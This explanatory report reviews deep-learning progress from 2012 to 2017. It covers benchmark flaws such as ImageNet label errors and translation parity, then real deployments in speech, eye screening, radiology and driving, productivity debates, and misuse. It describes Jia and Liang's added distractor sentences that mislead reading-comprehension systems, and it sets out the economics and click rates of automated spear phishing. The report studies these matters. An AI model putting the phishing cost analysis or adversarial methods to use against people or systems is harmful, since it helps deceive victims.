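| The ten that workers selected most often in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The scores vary by 14 points across the three sets, about as much as they vary among all the post-AlexNet networks the team tested. Some shares were based on only ten workers, so the match with the original photographs was approximate, and the first set probably contains more borderline pictures than the original.

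People may handle such pictures better than networks do. The team also rebuilt the test for CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, and gave people the images that were hardest for the networks. On average, people did about as well on the new images as on the old ones.

An accuracy of 98% depends on the choice of photographs as well as on the system. The network that was most accurate on the original photographs had a top-5 accuracy of 96% on them and 90% on the new ones. That drop equals about five years of progress in the contest.

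### Wrong and incomplete labels

About 12% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 photographs and could consult suggestions from AI models. In 4,150 photographs, the labelled object is missing but an object from another of the 1,000 categories is present. Another 1,886 show nothing from any category. A third of all the photographs show objects from more than one category, though the original dataset gives each only one label.

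Earlier checks had found far fewer errors. Deng and colleagues judged that 99.7% of the pictures they sampled matched their labels, and Russakovsky and colleagues found only about five wrong labels in the first annotator's 1,500 photographs. The labelling method probably explains much of the difference. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, pointed out that each picture got its label from the search that had found it. Workers only confirmed that label, without knowing the other categories. A worker who sees a snake on sand next to a description of the Saharan horned viper is likely to confirm the label. Volkov and colleagues traced one of these photographs to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake was a sidewinder, which looks almost identical.

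The share of wrong labels is still uncertain. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), an earlier relabelling, left 3,163 photographs with no valid label, compared with 1,886 in the newer one. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of photographs. Estimates of the share of photographs that show several objects range from 11% to 33%, partly because annotators who look harder find more. Volkov's team, for example, at first marked even objects a few dozen pixels across.

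Giving each picture a single label often makes a network look worse than it is. For example, "wing" is a reasonable answer for a picture of an airliner, but it counts as an error if the label is "airliner". In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), researchers showed online workers the answers that the benchmark had counted as errors. When the researchers accepted any answer that at least four out of five workers considered correct, the error rates fell drastically. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower on photographs with several objects, but the difference almost disappeared when naming any of the objects counted as correct. They also found that people agreed more often with more accurate networks' answers, which is further evidence that the progress was real.

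Wrong labels can also raise a score. In 2017, the winner's five guesses missed the recorded label on about 2.3% of photographs. If 12% of the labels in the contest's test set were also wrong, the winner must have matched a wrong label on at least about 9.7% of photographs. Some of these matches are easy to explain, since a list of five similar snakes will often include both the correct snake and the one recorded by mistake.

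Some correct answers probably come from patterns in how the dataset was labeled, which a network learns in training. Some photographs show soldiers wearing a pickelhaube, the spiked German helmet. People tend to choose "military uniform" as the main object, but the label is "pickelhaube", and networks usually gave that answer. Tsipras and colleagues asked people to pick the main object in photographs with several objects. In nearly a third of these photographs, most people picked an object that differed from the label. The networks still matched the label much more often than a random choice among the objects would have.

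On Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a recent general-purpose OpenAI model that learned from other data, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while that of EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had already found on 625 of the categories that correcting the labels almost halved the gap between the best general models and networks trained on ImageNet. Part of the gap had existed because the ImageNet-trained networks had learned the benchmark's mistakes.

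Label errors cast much more doubt on the last few points gained by 2017 than on AlexNet's large lead in 2012. As scores approach the maximum, wrong labels account for a larger share of the remaining errors. Guo tested 66 networks trained on ImageNet on its validation photographs and found 1,892 photographs that every network got wrong. Of those that could be clearly judged, 61% had a wrong label, and only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object.

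Labeling errors also affect tests that researchers deliberately make harder by keeping only the pictures that networks get wrong. According to the new labels, none of the accepted answers is correct for 32% of the ImageNet photographs in one such test, ImageNet-Hard. In ImageNet-A, a similar test for which people chose clear pictures by hand, about 10% of the labels were wrong, a share no higher than in ImageNet itself.

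Tests that ask a system to find every object in a picture have a related problem, because the system may lose points for finding an object that the annotators left unmarked. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports a recount of the objects in several of these tests, including groups and regions that the original annotators had deliberately ignored. The count rose by 8.6% for Pascal VOC and by 40% for COCO.

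### One extra sentence

In reading comprehension, a small change to the test lowered scores more. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. One paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. A leading system correctly answered "John Elway", but it answered "Jeff Dean" after the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".

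A program wrote these sentences by replacing names, numbers and other important words in the question with similar or opposite ones, adding a false answer of the right type, and turning the result into a statement. Online workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer, leaving up to five sentences per question. Jia and Liang tested 16 published systems with one of these at random, and again with whichever sentence lowered the system's score most. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The average in the middle column is calculated from the systems' individual results.

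| | Original paragraph | One random added sentence | Most harmful added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Simple classifier | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| Best system on the original test | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The middle column gives the fairer comparison with people. Anyone who answers five versions of a question has five chances to make a mistake, so taking the worst result exaggerates how much the sentences confused people. With one random sentence, people lost 3.4 points and the systems lost 28.8.

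The gains on SQuAD held up less well than those on ImageNet. The best system led the simple classifier by 30.7 points on the original test, but by 19.4 when a random sentence was added and 16.2 when the most harmful one was. The ranking also changed. With the most harmful sentence, one system fell from 75.4 to 29.4, below another that fell from 69.3 to 37.8. A good part of the progress seems to have come from better ways of finding the sentence that most resembles the question. This works well on ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs because they seldom contain a second sentence so similar.

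The comparison with ImageNet is imperfect because Recht and colleagues tried to match the original photographs, while Jia and Liang designed their sentences to mislead. Still, a real document may contain similar statements about two people or two years, and a useful system has to distinguish between them.

### Rechecking a claim about translation

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, published by Microsoft researchers in March 2018, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of human and machine translations. Under this definition, a test too insensitive to detect a difference also produces parity. The raters were bilingual online workers who judged sentences in random order, without the rest of the article. Microsoft released all the translations, so other researchers could repeat the comparison.

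In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) showed professional translators the human and machine versions side by side. Some judged which version better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese text. Others saw only the English and judged which was better written. Both groups compared single sentences and whole articles.

| Question | Preferred the machine, single sentences | Preferred the machine, whole articles |
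|---|---|---|
| Which gives the meaning better? | 50% | 37% |
| Which is better English? | 32% | 22% |

When the translators judged single sentences for meaning, they chose the machine's version 103 times and the human's 86 times, a difference small enough to be chance. This agrees with Microsoft's result. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human version by 104 to 74. The machine translated each sentence separately, so its translations could be inconsistent from one sentence to the next. In a six-sentence article about an app, the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", each of which could seem acceptable in a sentence read on its own.

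Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another problem with the test. Only half of its Chinese sentences came from Chinese newspapers. The other half were English news that people had translated into Chinese, so the machine was translating it back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the original Chinese half had a vocabulary about 13% more varied. When Toral and colleagues separated the two halves, human translations ranked clearly higher than the machine's for text first written in Chinese. The machine ranked slightly higher for text first written in English, but the difference was not significant.

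The results also depended on the raters' expertise. On a scale built from the rankings, human translations scored 1.05 points higher than Microsoft's machine translations when professional translators judged them, but only 0.38 points higher when the judges were bilingual researchers without translation training.

Both studies were small. Toral and colleagues had five raters, only two of them professional translators, and raters in both studies often disagreed with one another. But the two studies had similar results, and each team found a specific weakness in the original test. Toral and colleagues' raters still placed the system far above the version of Google Translate in the same comparison, so translation had improved a great deal even though the claim of parity did not hold up.

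### Which tasks had scores

Researchers also tend to choose tractable tasks, as Brundage and colleagues warned, so the tasks with scores were not a random sample. They wrote that a task is promising for AI if it has an exact simulation, gives quick signals of progress, has plenty of examples of people doing it well, or needs no common sense. Go had an exact simulation and translation had millions of examples, while housework has neither and has no famous leaderboard.

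A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that researchers try 100 tasks. Ten improve by 20 points a year and the other 90 by one point. If only the ten successes attract contests and appear on graphs, AI seems to be improving by 20 points a year. The average over all 100 is

(10 × 20 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 2.9 points.

The ten gains are still real, but it would be a mistake to expect the same pace on a new task, because the systems of the time were too specialised to move easily from one task to another. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who helped write the first AI Index, praised the advances in images and speech. But according to MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn’t as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017), the systems behind them could do little else and could not adapt to even a slight change in the task.

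### What a gain can support

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark much like an intelligence test. A score measures performance on the test, and any broader conclusion needs further assumptions, each with its own evidence. To conclude from ImageNet scores that computers became better at recognising images, one has to assume that the gains carry over from the test photographs to new photographs of the same kind, then to other collections of images, and finally to image recognition in general.

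The ranking of methods changes little across the first two steps. Recht and colleagues' retest supports this for the first. For the second, Freiesleben and Zezulka cite one study in which 16 networks kept almost the same order on other image tasks, and another in which six well-known methods brought similar improvements when researchers trained them on a different dataset, ImageNot. The accuracy figures do change, and often fall sharply after small changes to the pictures.

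The last step is partly a matter of judgement, because it depends on whether the scoring rule captures what people mean by recognising an image. Top-5 error does so imperfectly. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer in a street, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" count as correct because one of them is right. Two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign would get no credit, although those guesses make far more sense.

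Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is more reliable for ranking methods than for predicting how often a method will be right on other images. The results from 2012 to 2015 are good evidence that residual networks recognise images better than AlexNet does, but they don't show that a residual network would be wrong only 3.57% of the time on a hospital's scans or images from a factory's cameras.

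A ranking that includes people is less likely to hold on a new test than a ranking of networks alone, because networks tend to lose similar amounts of accuracy when a test changes, while people may lose much less. The best network's top-5 accuracy was 96% on the original ImageNet photographs, just above the human benchmark of 95%, but only 90% on the new ones. Recht and colleagues did not report a human score for the new photographs, but if a trained annotator still got about 95% of them right, the annotator would outscore the best network.

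## How did the gains make AI useful outside research?

Deep learning reached the public first in speech recognition, photo search and translation, mostly between 2012 and 2016. Medical imaging and self-driving cars took far longer, although their early results looked just as promising. A better benchmark score leads to a useful product only if the error rate is low enough for the purpose, each use is cheap, the training data resemble the data the system will process in practice, and users can tolerate the remaining mistakes.

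### Voice assistants and photo search

Suppose a voice command has ten words and a speech recogniser gets each word wrong with probability e. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake on one word doesn't make a mistake on another more or less likely, the chance of getting the whole command right is

(1 − e)^10.

| Word error rate | Commands with all ten words right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 11% |
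| 10% | 35% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 1% | 90% |

A fall in word error rate from 20% to 5% therefore makes fully correct commands more than five times as common. In practice errors cluster, because a noisy kitchen or an unfamiliar accent affects every word in a command. If half of all commands have no errors and the other half, spoken in difficult conditions, have a 10% word error rate, the average is still 5%, but 67% of all commands are fully correct, compared with only 35% of those spoken in difficult conditions.

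Google reported that the word error rate of its speech recognition fell from 23% in 2013 to 4.9% in 2017, so its users saw roughly the improvement shown in the table. Apple moved Siri to neural networks in 2014 and reported that errors had fallen by at least half. Amazon began selling the Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, later that year. Users of such devices usually lose only a few seconds to a mistake, since they can repeat the command.

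Photo search moved from the laboratory to the public even faster. In 2013 Google launched a search that could find uncaptioned pictures of flowers or beaches in a user's collection. It used networks similar to AlexNet, and Google said the work had taken a little over six months. Most people would hardly mind if a search for beaches returned one desert among twenty pictures, but some mistakes are much worse, and an average error rate counts them all equally. In 2015 Google Photos labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and blocked the label, so the product could no longer find pictures of gorillas.

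### What it cost to translate a sentence

In September 2016, Google Translate replaced its phrase-based system with a neural network for translating Chinese to English. By November, it was using neural networks to translate between English and eight other languages. Human raters clearly preferred the new translations, but the network needed a lot of computation for every sentence, and the service was free.

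*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports how long the network took to translate 6,003 sentences on three kinds of hardware. The last column below shows how many machines would have to run nonstop to translate 4.5 billion such sentences a day. Facebook's networks made that many translations a day in 2017, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019).

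| Hardware in each machine | Time for 6,003 sentences | Time per sentence | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary processors | 1,322 seconds | 0.22 seconds | 11,500 |
| The same with a GPU | 3,028 seconds | 0.50 seconds | 26,300 |
| The same with Google's own chip | 384 seconds | 0.06 seconds | 3,300 |

The GPU was the slowest, partly because it had to exchange data with the ordinary processors at every step. Google's chip did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit whole numbers, which are less precise but much quicker to multiply, and the BLEU score hardly changed (31.21 instead of 31.20). Google used these chips to serve the public.

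The engineers also had to decide which improvements were worth keeping. An extra stage of training raised the BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44, so they left that stage out when they tested the network on Google's own data.

Some of the remaining mistakes were hard for readers to notice. In one test sentence, recent events had "unnerved foreign investors". The network's French translation was fluent, but it meant that the events had attracted the investors. The old phrase-based program got this right. The risk of such mistakes is easier to accept for a tourist reading a menu than for a bank.

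### Reading eyes and skin

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Doctors can detect this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, in photographs of the eye. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained Google networks on 128,175 of these photographs, each graded three to seven times by eye doctors. The networks had already learned to sort ImageNet photographs, which made training faster and the results better.

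A medical test needs two measures of accuracy, because missing a disease and raising a false alarm have different consequences. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly identifies as healthy. The system gives each photograph a number between 0 and 1, and users choose the threshold above which the result counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms.

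The main test used 8,788 photographs from American screening sites. Eight eye doctors judged, by majority, that 683 of the photographs showed damage serious enough for closer follow-up. The case counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.3% | 97.5% |
| Specificity | 98.1% | 93.4% |
| Cases found | 617 | 666 |
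| Cases missed | 66 | 17 |
| False alarms | 154 | 535 |

The lower threshold probably suits screening better, because it finds 49 more cases and a doctor can check the extra false alarms, of which there are about 380. Results on photographs from three French hospitals were similar. But the test left out the 12% of American photographs that the doctors did not consider fully gradable.

In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) took the same network design, also trained first on ImageNet, and trained it further on 129,450 images of skin conditions. They tested it on lesions that a biopsy had confirmed as cancerous or harmless, and asked at least 21 dermatologists whether they would biopsy or treat each lesion or reassure the patient. The network did better than most of the dermatologists.

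These tests were small. The one for melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, used 130 ordinary photographs. Only 33 showed melanomas, so each one missed lowered the sensitivity by three percentage points. The researchers also removed blurred and distant pictures. Dermatologists in a clinic can examine the patient and ask how long a mole has been there, but in the study they had only an image. Both teams wrote that their systems still needed testing in clinics.

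### The eye test in the clinic

Google tried its eye-screening system in Thailand, which had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). MIT Technology Review's article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* describes the problems. Specialists elsewhere could take up to ten weeks to examine a photograph, while the system could in principle answer within ten minutes. But nurses often took the pictures in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of them. Patients whose pictures were rejected had to visit a specialist on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients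 in two hours.

The developers had set the system to reject poor images to keep its accuracy high. This protected patients from wrong answers, but it left patients and nurses to deal with the rejected images, and the published sensitivity and specificity did not measure that burden.

Eye screening has since become an established use of medical AI, though most national screening programmes have not adopted it widely. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician lists three systems cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the first in 2018, and describes national use in Singapore. The products vary widely in performance. When researchers tested eight of them on about 200,000 routine screening visits in London, the rate of false alarms for people with no visible disease ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. In England, which screens 2.2 million people a year, the best product would reduce human graders'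 workload by about 1.7 million cases and the worst by only 572,000.

The main benefit of AI eye tests may be that more people get their eyes examined. In a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, everyone offered an AI test at their ordinary appointment completed the eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist.

### Radiology ten years after Hinton's forecast

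In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, because he expected deep learning to do the job better within five years, or perhaps ten. Demand for radiologists has instead kept growing, and they earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, adds that the San Francisco Bay Area has a shortage of 600 imaging technologists. Technologists operate the scanners and don't interpret the results, so the shortage is better evidence of demand for scans than of weakness in AI.

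AI has entered radiology. By 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for that field. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that find abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and some that draft a first interpretation.

One reason these tools haven't replaced radiologists is that most look for only one or a few problems, while a radiologist has to notice anything that is wrong. Combining many narrow tools doesn't easily solve this. Suppose a hospital runs 50 of them on every scan and each wrongly flags 1% of healthy patients. If their errors are independent, the share of healthy patients with at least one false alarm is

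1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40%.

Developers are now building broader systems. In September 2026, *Science* published a general medical-imaging model from Alibaba, according to the Sina news report *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026).

A second reason is that a tool can do well on one collection of scans and fail on others. During the covid pandemic, researchers built hundreds of tools to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. MIT Technology Review (2021) reported that none made a real difference and that some could have done harm. One team found that its network was predicting serious illness partly from whether the patient had been lying down for the scan. Very ill patients are more likely to lie down, so this worked on the training data, but a patient's position does not show the condition of the lungs.

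Radiologists also advise other doctors, choose which scans to take and are legally responsible for the result. If AI makes reading a scan quicker, hospitals may order more scans. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The recent systems give some support to his claim about the direction. They also create a problem for training doctors, because, as Wu points out, a doctor can't safely hand over a task without understanding it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

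### Self-driving cars

Google began working on self-driving cars in 2009. By 2016 several carmakers expected to sell or operate them within about five years, and Ford promised a taxi without a steering wheel by 2021. Deep networks had made it much easier to recognise pedestrians, signs and other cars in camera images. But a driving system must also predict what people will do, and a rare mistake can kill someone.

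Rare mistakes are hard to measure. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out in 2016 how much test driving it would take to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a car has a fatal crash rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). A company that wants 95% confidence needs this chance to be no more than 5% for a car as dangerous as a human driver:

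n = ln(20) / r = 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years, and the count would have to start again after a major change to the software. Simulations and data on minor crashes can shorten the process but only partly replace driving.

Accidents caused further delays. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its software had kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding the project the following year.

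Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. In early 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its researchers calculated that over 56.7 million miles its cars had about 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. That is strong evidence on injuries, but the distance is only about a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to assess deaths. Waymo also makes the task easier by operating in areas it has mapped in detail and having staff who can advise remotely when a car has difficulty. Driverless taxis now operate commercially in some cities, but most vehicles still need a driver.

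### Deep learning in other sciences

Scientists had many tasks that resembled the benchmarks, and free frameworks let them train their own networks. According to Dean, biologists in the 1970s needed about ten years to map some 300 neurons in a worm by hand, but by 2020 deep networks for analysing images had made it practical to map connections in the brain of a fly, which has about 100,000 neurons. In genetics, the program DeepVariant uses a convolutional network to distinguish real differences in DNA from sequencing errors. Networks that model rivers help authorities send flood warnings in India and Bangladesh. The best-known case is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

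In *From inference to prediction* (2026), Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski measured the spread of machine learning across the sciences by searching the titles and abstracts of research papers for 255 machine learning terms. They found 4.9 million matching papers from 1990 to 2025. In the 1990s, such papers made up less than 2% of the output in every broad area of science. Their share jumped in 2015, most in the physical sciences, which in this study include computer science. Over the whole period, they made up 15% of papers in computer science, 6% in engineering and 3% in medicine.

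These totals overstate the use of modern AI because they include old statistical methods such as logistic regression, which was the most frequent term. But deep learning has grown faster than the scientific literature as a whole since about 2015 in the physical, life, health and social sciences. In the health and social sciences, the older regression methods have grown more slowly than the literature.

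The change has made it harder for scientists to examine the models they use. A regression gives a doctor a weight for each risk factor, such as age or blood pressure, while a deep network may predict better without showing what its prediction depends on. Until 2021 researchers mostly trained these networks themselves and could report the data they had used. Since 2022 the fastest growth has been in papers about large language models, and many of these models are commercial products whose training data and weights outside scientists can't inspect.

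### A general-purpose technology with weak growth

Economists call an invention a general-purpose technology if people can use it in most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions. The steam engine was first used to pump water out of mines, but it later made railways possible, and railways led to standard time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that machine learning has the same three features. Its spread through the sciences is evidence that it can be used widely, and the scores from 2012 to 2017 are evidence that it keeps improving.

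Productivity grew slowly even though AI was improving quickly. Labour productivity is the value of what an economy produces divided by the hours people work. In the United States it grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. Productivity growth also slowed in 28 of 29 other countries with comparable data. The economist Robert Solow had noticed something similar in 1987, when computers seemed to be everywhere but their effect did not show up in the productivity statistics.

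Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider four explanations for why productivity growth slowed even as AI improved. First, AI may not deliver what people hope. Second, the statistics may miss benefits such as free online services, although several studies found that this explains little of the slowdown, and statistics missed benefits before it too. Third, a few companies may keep most of the gains, and some uses of AI, as in online advertising, mainly take business from competitors. They favour the fourth, that companies need years to install a new technology and reorganise their work around it.

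Such delays can make productivity seem to fall at first. Suppose a company's 100 workers make 100 units a day. If five of them spend a year preparing data and redesigning the work, measured output falls to 95 units for the same hours, because the statistics omit most of what the five are building. If the new process later lets 100 workers make 110 units, measured productivity rises above its original level. On a graph, the fall and rise look like a J.

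The economists also calculated what single uses might add. The United States had 3.5 million professional drivers in 2016 and 122 million private-sector employees outside farming. If self-driving vehicles reduced the number of drivers needed to 1.5 million, 120 million people could do the same work as before, and productivity would rise by

122 / 120 − 1 ≈ 1.7%,

or about 0.17% a year if the change took ten years. Ten years after those employment figures, nothing close to this has happened to drivers, which supports the argument about delay but also shows how easily such scenarios can be too optimistic about dates.

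Robert Gordon, an economist who studies long-run growth, regards the fast growth of 1995 to 2004 as a one-off gain from computers and expects slow growth to remain normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the past is a poor guide, since growth in one decade explains less than 1% of the variation in growth in the next. This weakens Gordon's forecast, but it isn't evidence that growth will be faster. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise the combined productivity of labour and capital by at most about 0.7% over ten years, because he expected companies to find it profitable to automate only about 5% of the work in the economy. He based his estimate on what AI systems could do in 2023, and later systems can do much more.

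According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, American labour productivity rose by about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and by about 1.8% a year from late 2019 to mid-2025. The pandemic changed how and where people worked during the second period, and language models came into wide use near its end, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures whether the advances of 2012 to 2017 contributed, or by how much.

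## Why did the gains make AI a security concern?

Software that finds one person in a holiday album can also find that person in footage from street cameras. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2018 that many advances in AI could similarly be put to harmful use. They considered only deliberate misuse of technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, so they based their forecast on what researchers had shown to be possible.

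### Six properties and three predictions

The argument starts from six properties of AI. It is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve helpful and harmful ends. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, can help engineers fix them and criminals exploit them. AI systems are often efficient and scalable. Once trained, they do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and adding computers or copies gets more of it done. They can exceed human ability, as AlphaGo did. They can increase anonymity and psychological distance, because someone who sends a machine doesn't have to be present or look at the victim. They spread quickly, since researchers publish their methods and others often reproduce them within days or weeks. They also have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks, and can fail in ways that a person never would.

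Brundage and colleagues derived three predictions from these properties, assuming that nobody developed adequate defences. Existing threats would expand, because cheap systems that are easy to copy would let more people carry out attacks, more often and against more targets. New threats would also appear. Some would depend on abilities that people lack, such as steering every drone in a large swarm at once, and others would exploit weaknesses in the victims' own AI systems. Finally, the typical attack would become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit a weakness in an AI system.

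### Phishing as a trade-off

Phishing is an attempt to trick someone into giving away money or information, usually with a message that seems to come from a trustworthy sender. Spear phishing uses a message tailored to one person. An attacker's expected profit from a message is

p × v − c,

where p is the chance that the recipient falls for it, v is the average gain from a success, and c is the cost of the message. Mass phishing can make money with a tiny p because c is almost zero. Spear phishing has a much higher p, but somebody has to research each target and write to them individually, so c is high too.

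This trade-off protected most people. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) examines why so few of the Internet's nearly two billion users came to harm each year, although many neglected basic security. It argues that an attack requiring effort for each victim is profitable only against people who are worth far more than average and whom the attacker can identify. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken the trade-off by automating the research and the writing.

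Their main evidence was a 2016 experiment by Seymour and Tully. *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* described an LSTM network that wrote short Twitter posts about subjects each target had been discussing and included a link that recorded clicks. In tests on 90 users, the success rate was between 30% and 66%, compared with 5% to 14% in earlier reports on mass phishing and 45% for spear phishing by hand. The comparison favors the program because it picked users who seemed likely to respond, and because Twitter users were accustomed to clumsy grammar and shortened links. An earlier, simpler program that wrote emails had received only two responses to 41 messages.

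Automated emails took longer to become convincing. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails written by the language model GPT had a click rate of 30% to 44%, while emails that people wrote using an expert set of rules had a rate of 69% to 79%. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 volunteers into four groups. Generic phishing emails had a click rate of 12%, while emails written by human experts and fully automated emails both had a rate of 54%.

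Each group had about 25 people, so the 95% interval around 54% runs from roughly 34% to 74%. The experts also wrote one message for their whole group, so the experiment doesn't show that the program could match messages written by hand for each target. The program did save labor, since the researchers needed about 34 minutes per target to do its work themselves, while the program cost about four cents per email.

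The next table shows what $1,000 would buy if an attacker's time were worth $20 an hour. The figures for generic messages are invented, and the others are calculated as if the 54% click rate would hold for any number of people.

| Type of message | Cost of each | Messages | Share who click | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | $0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Tailored by hand | $11.33 | 88 | 54% | 48 |
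| Tailored automatically | $0.04 | 25,000 | 54% | 13,500 |

Automation also makes people with less money worth attacking. If one click in 20 leads to a theft, the average theft must be above $420 (20 × 11.33 / 0.54) for a message tailored by hand to pay for itself, but only above about $1.50 for an automated message.

However, writing the message is only part of a scammer's work. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012), an economic analysis from Microsoft, treats people who respond but never pay as a cost to the scammer. When real victims are rare, this cost makes most attacks unprofitable. This may be one reason why Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI would raise profits by at most 50 times, even though the cost of a message fell by a factor of about 280.

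### Face recognition and surveillance

Facebook's DeepFace (2014) and Google's FaceNet (2015) used deep convolutional networks to recognize faces. Researchers tested such systems on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of about 13,000 news photographs, by having them judge whether two pictures showed the same person. People were right for about 97.5% of pairs, DeepFace for 97.35% and FaceNet for 99.63%.

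FaceNet turns each photograph into a list of 128 numbers. Its training used sets of three pictures, two of one person and one of somebody else, with the error

max(0, d(same) − d(different) + 0.2),

where d is the squared distance between two lists. If the two pictures of the same person are 0.5 apart and the stranger is 0.6 away, the error is 0.1, so training moves the stranger further off. At a distance of 0.9 the error is zero. The finished network can also compare people who were not in its training data, so a user can add someone to a watch list with a single photograph.

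Searching for a face in a crowd is harder than comparing two pictures. If 0.37% of comparisons between strangers produced a false match, a search through a million people would produce 3,700 false matches. Operators can set a stricter threshold, but then they miss more real matches. The National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2018 that the best system failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches of a very large database, down from 4% in 2014. It credited convolutional networks for much of the improvement.

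Brundage and colleagues expected the greatest effect in authoritarian states, many of which already collected data on most of their citizens but could not afford to make full use of it. This forecast soon came true. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that authorities in the Chinese city of Sanmenxia had used face recognition 500,000 times in one month to check whether residents were Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using face recognition to find and arrest a man who had staged a peaceful solo protest on the Moscow metro in 2019.

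Police in democracies also adopted facial recognition, and sometimes trusted it too much. In January 2020, officers in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he did not commit, after the software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a security video.

### Imitated voices and faces

By 2017 GANs could produce convincing portraits of people who did not exist. Synthetic speech was improving too. In DeepMind's 2016 tests of its WaveNet system, listeners rated the best earlier synthetic American English 3.86 out of 5, WaveNet 4.21 and recordings of people 4.55, so WaveNet closed about half the gap with human speech. The next year a Montreal start-up called Lyrebird said it could copy a person's voice from one minute of recordings. Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why such copies could not become indistinguishable from real speech.

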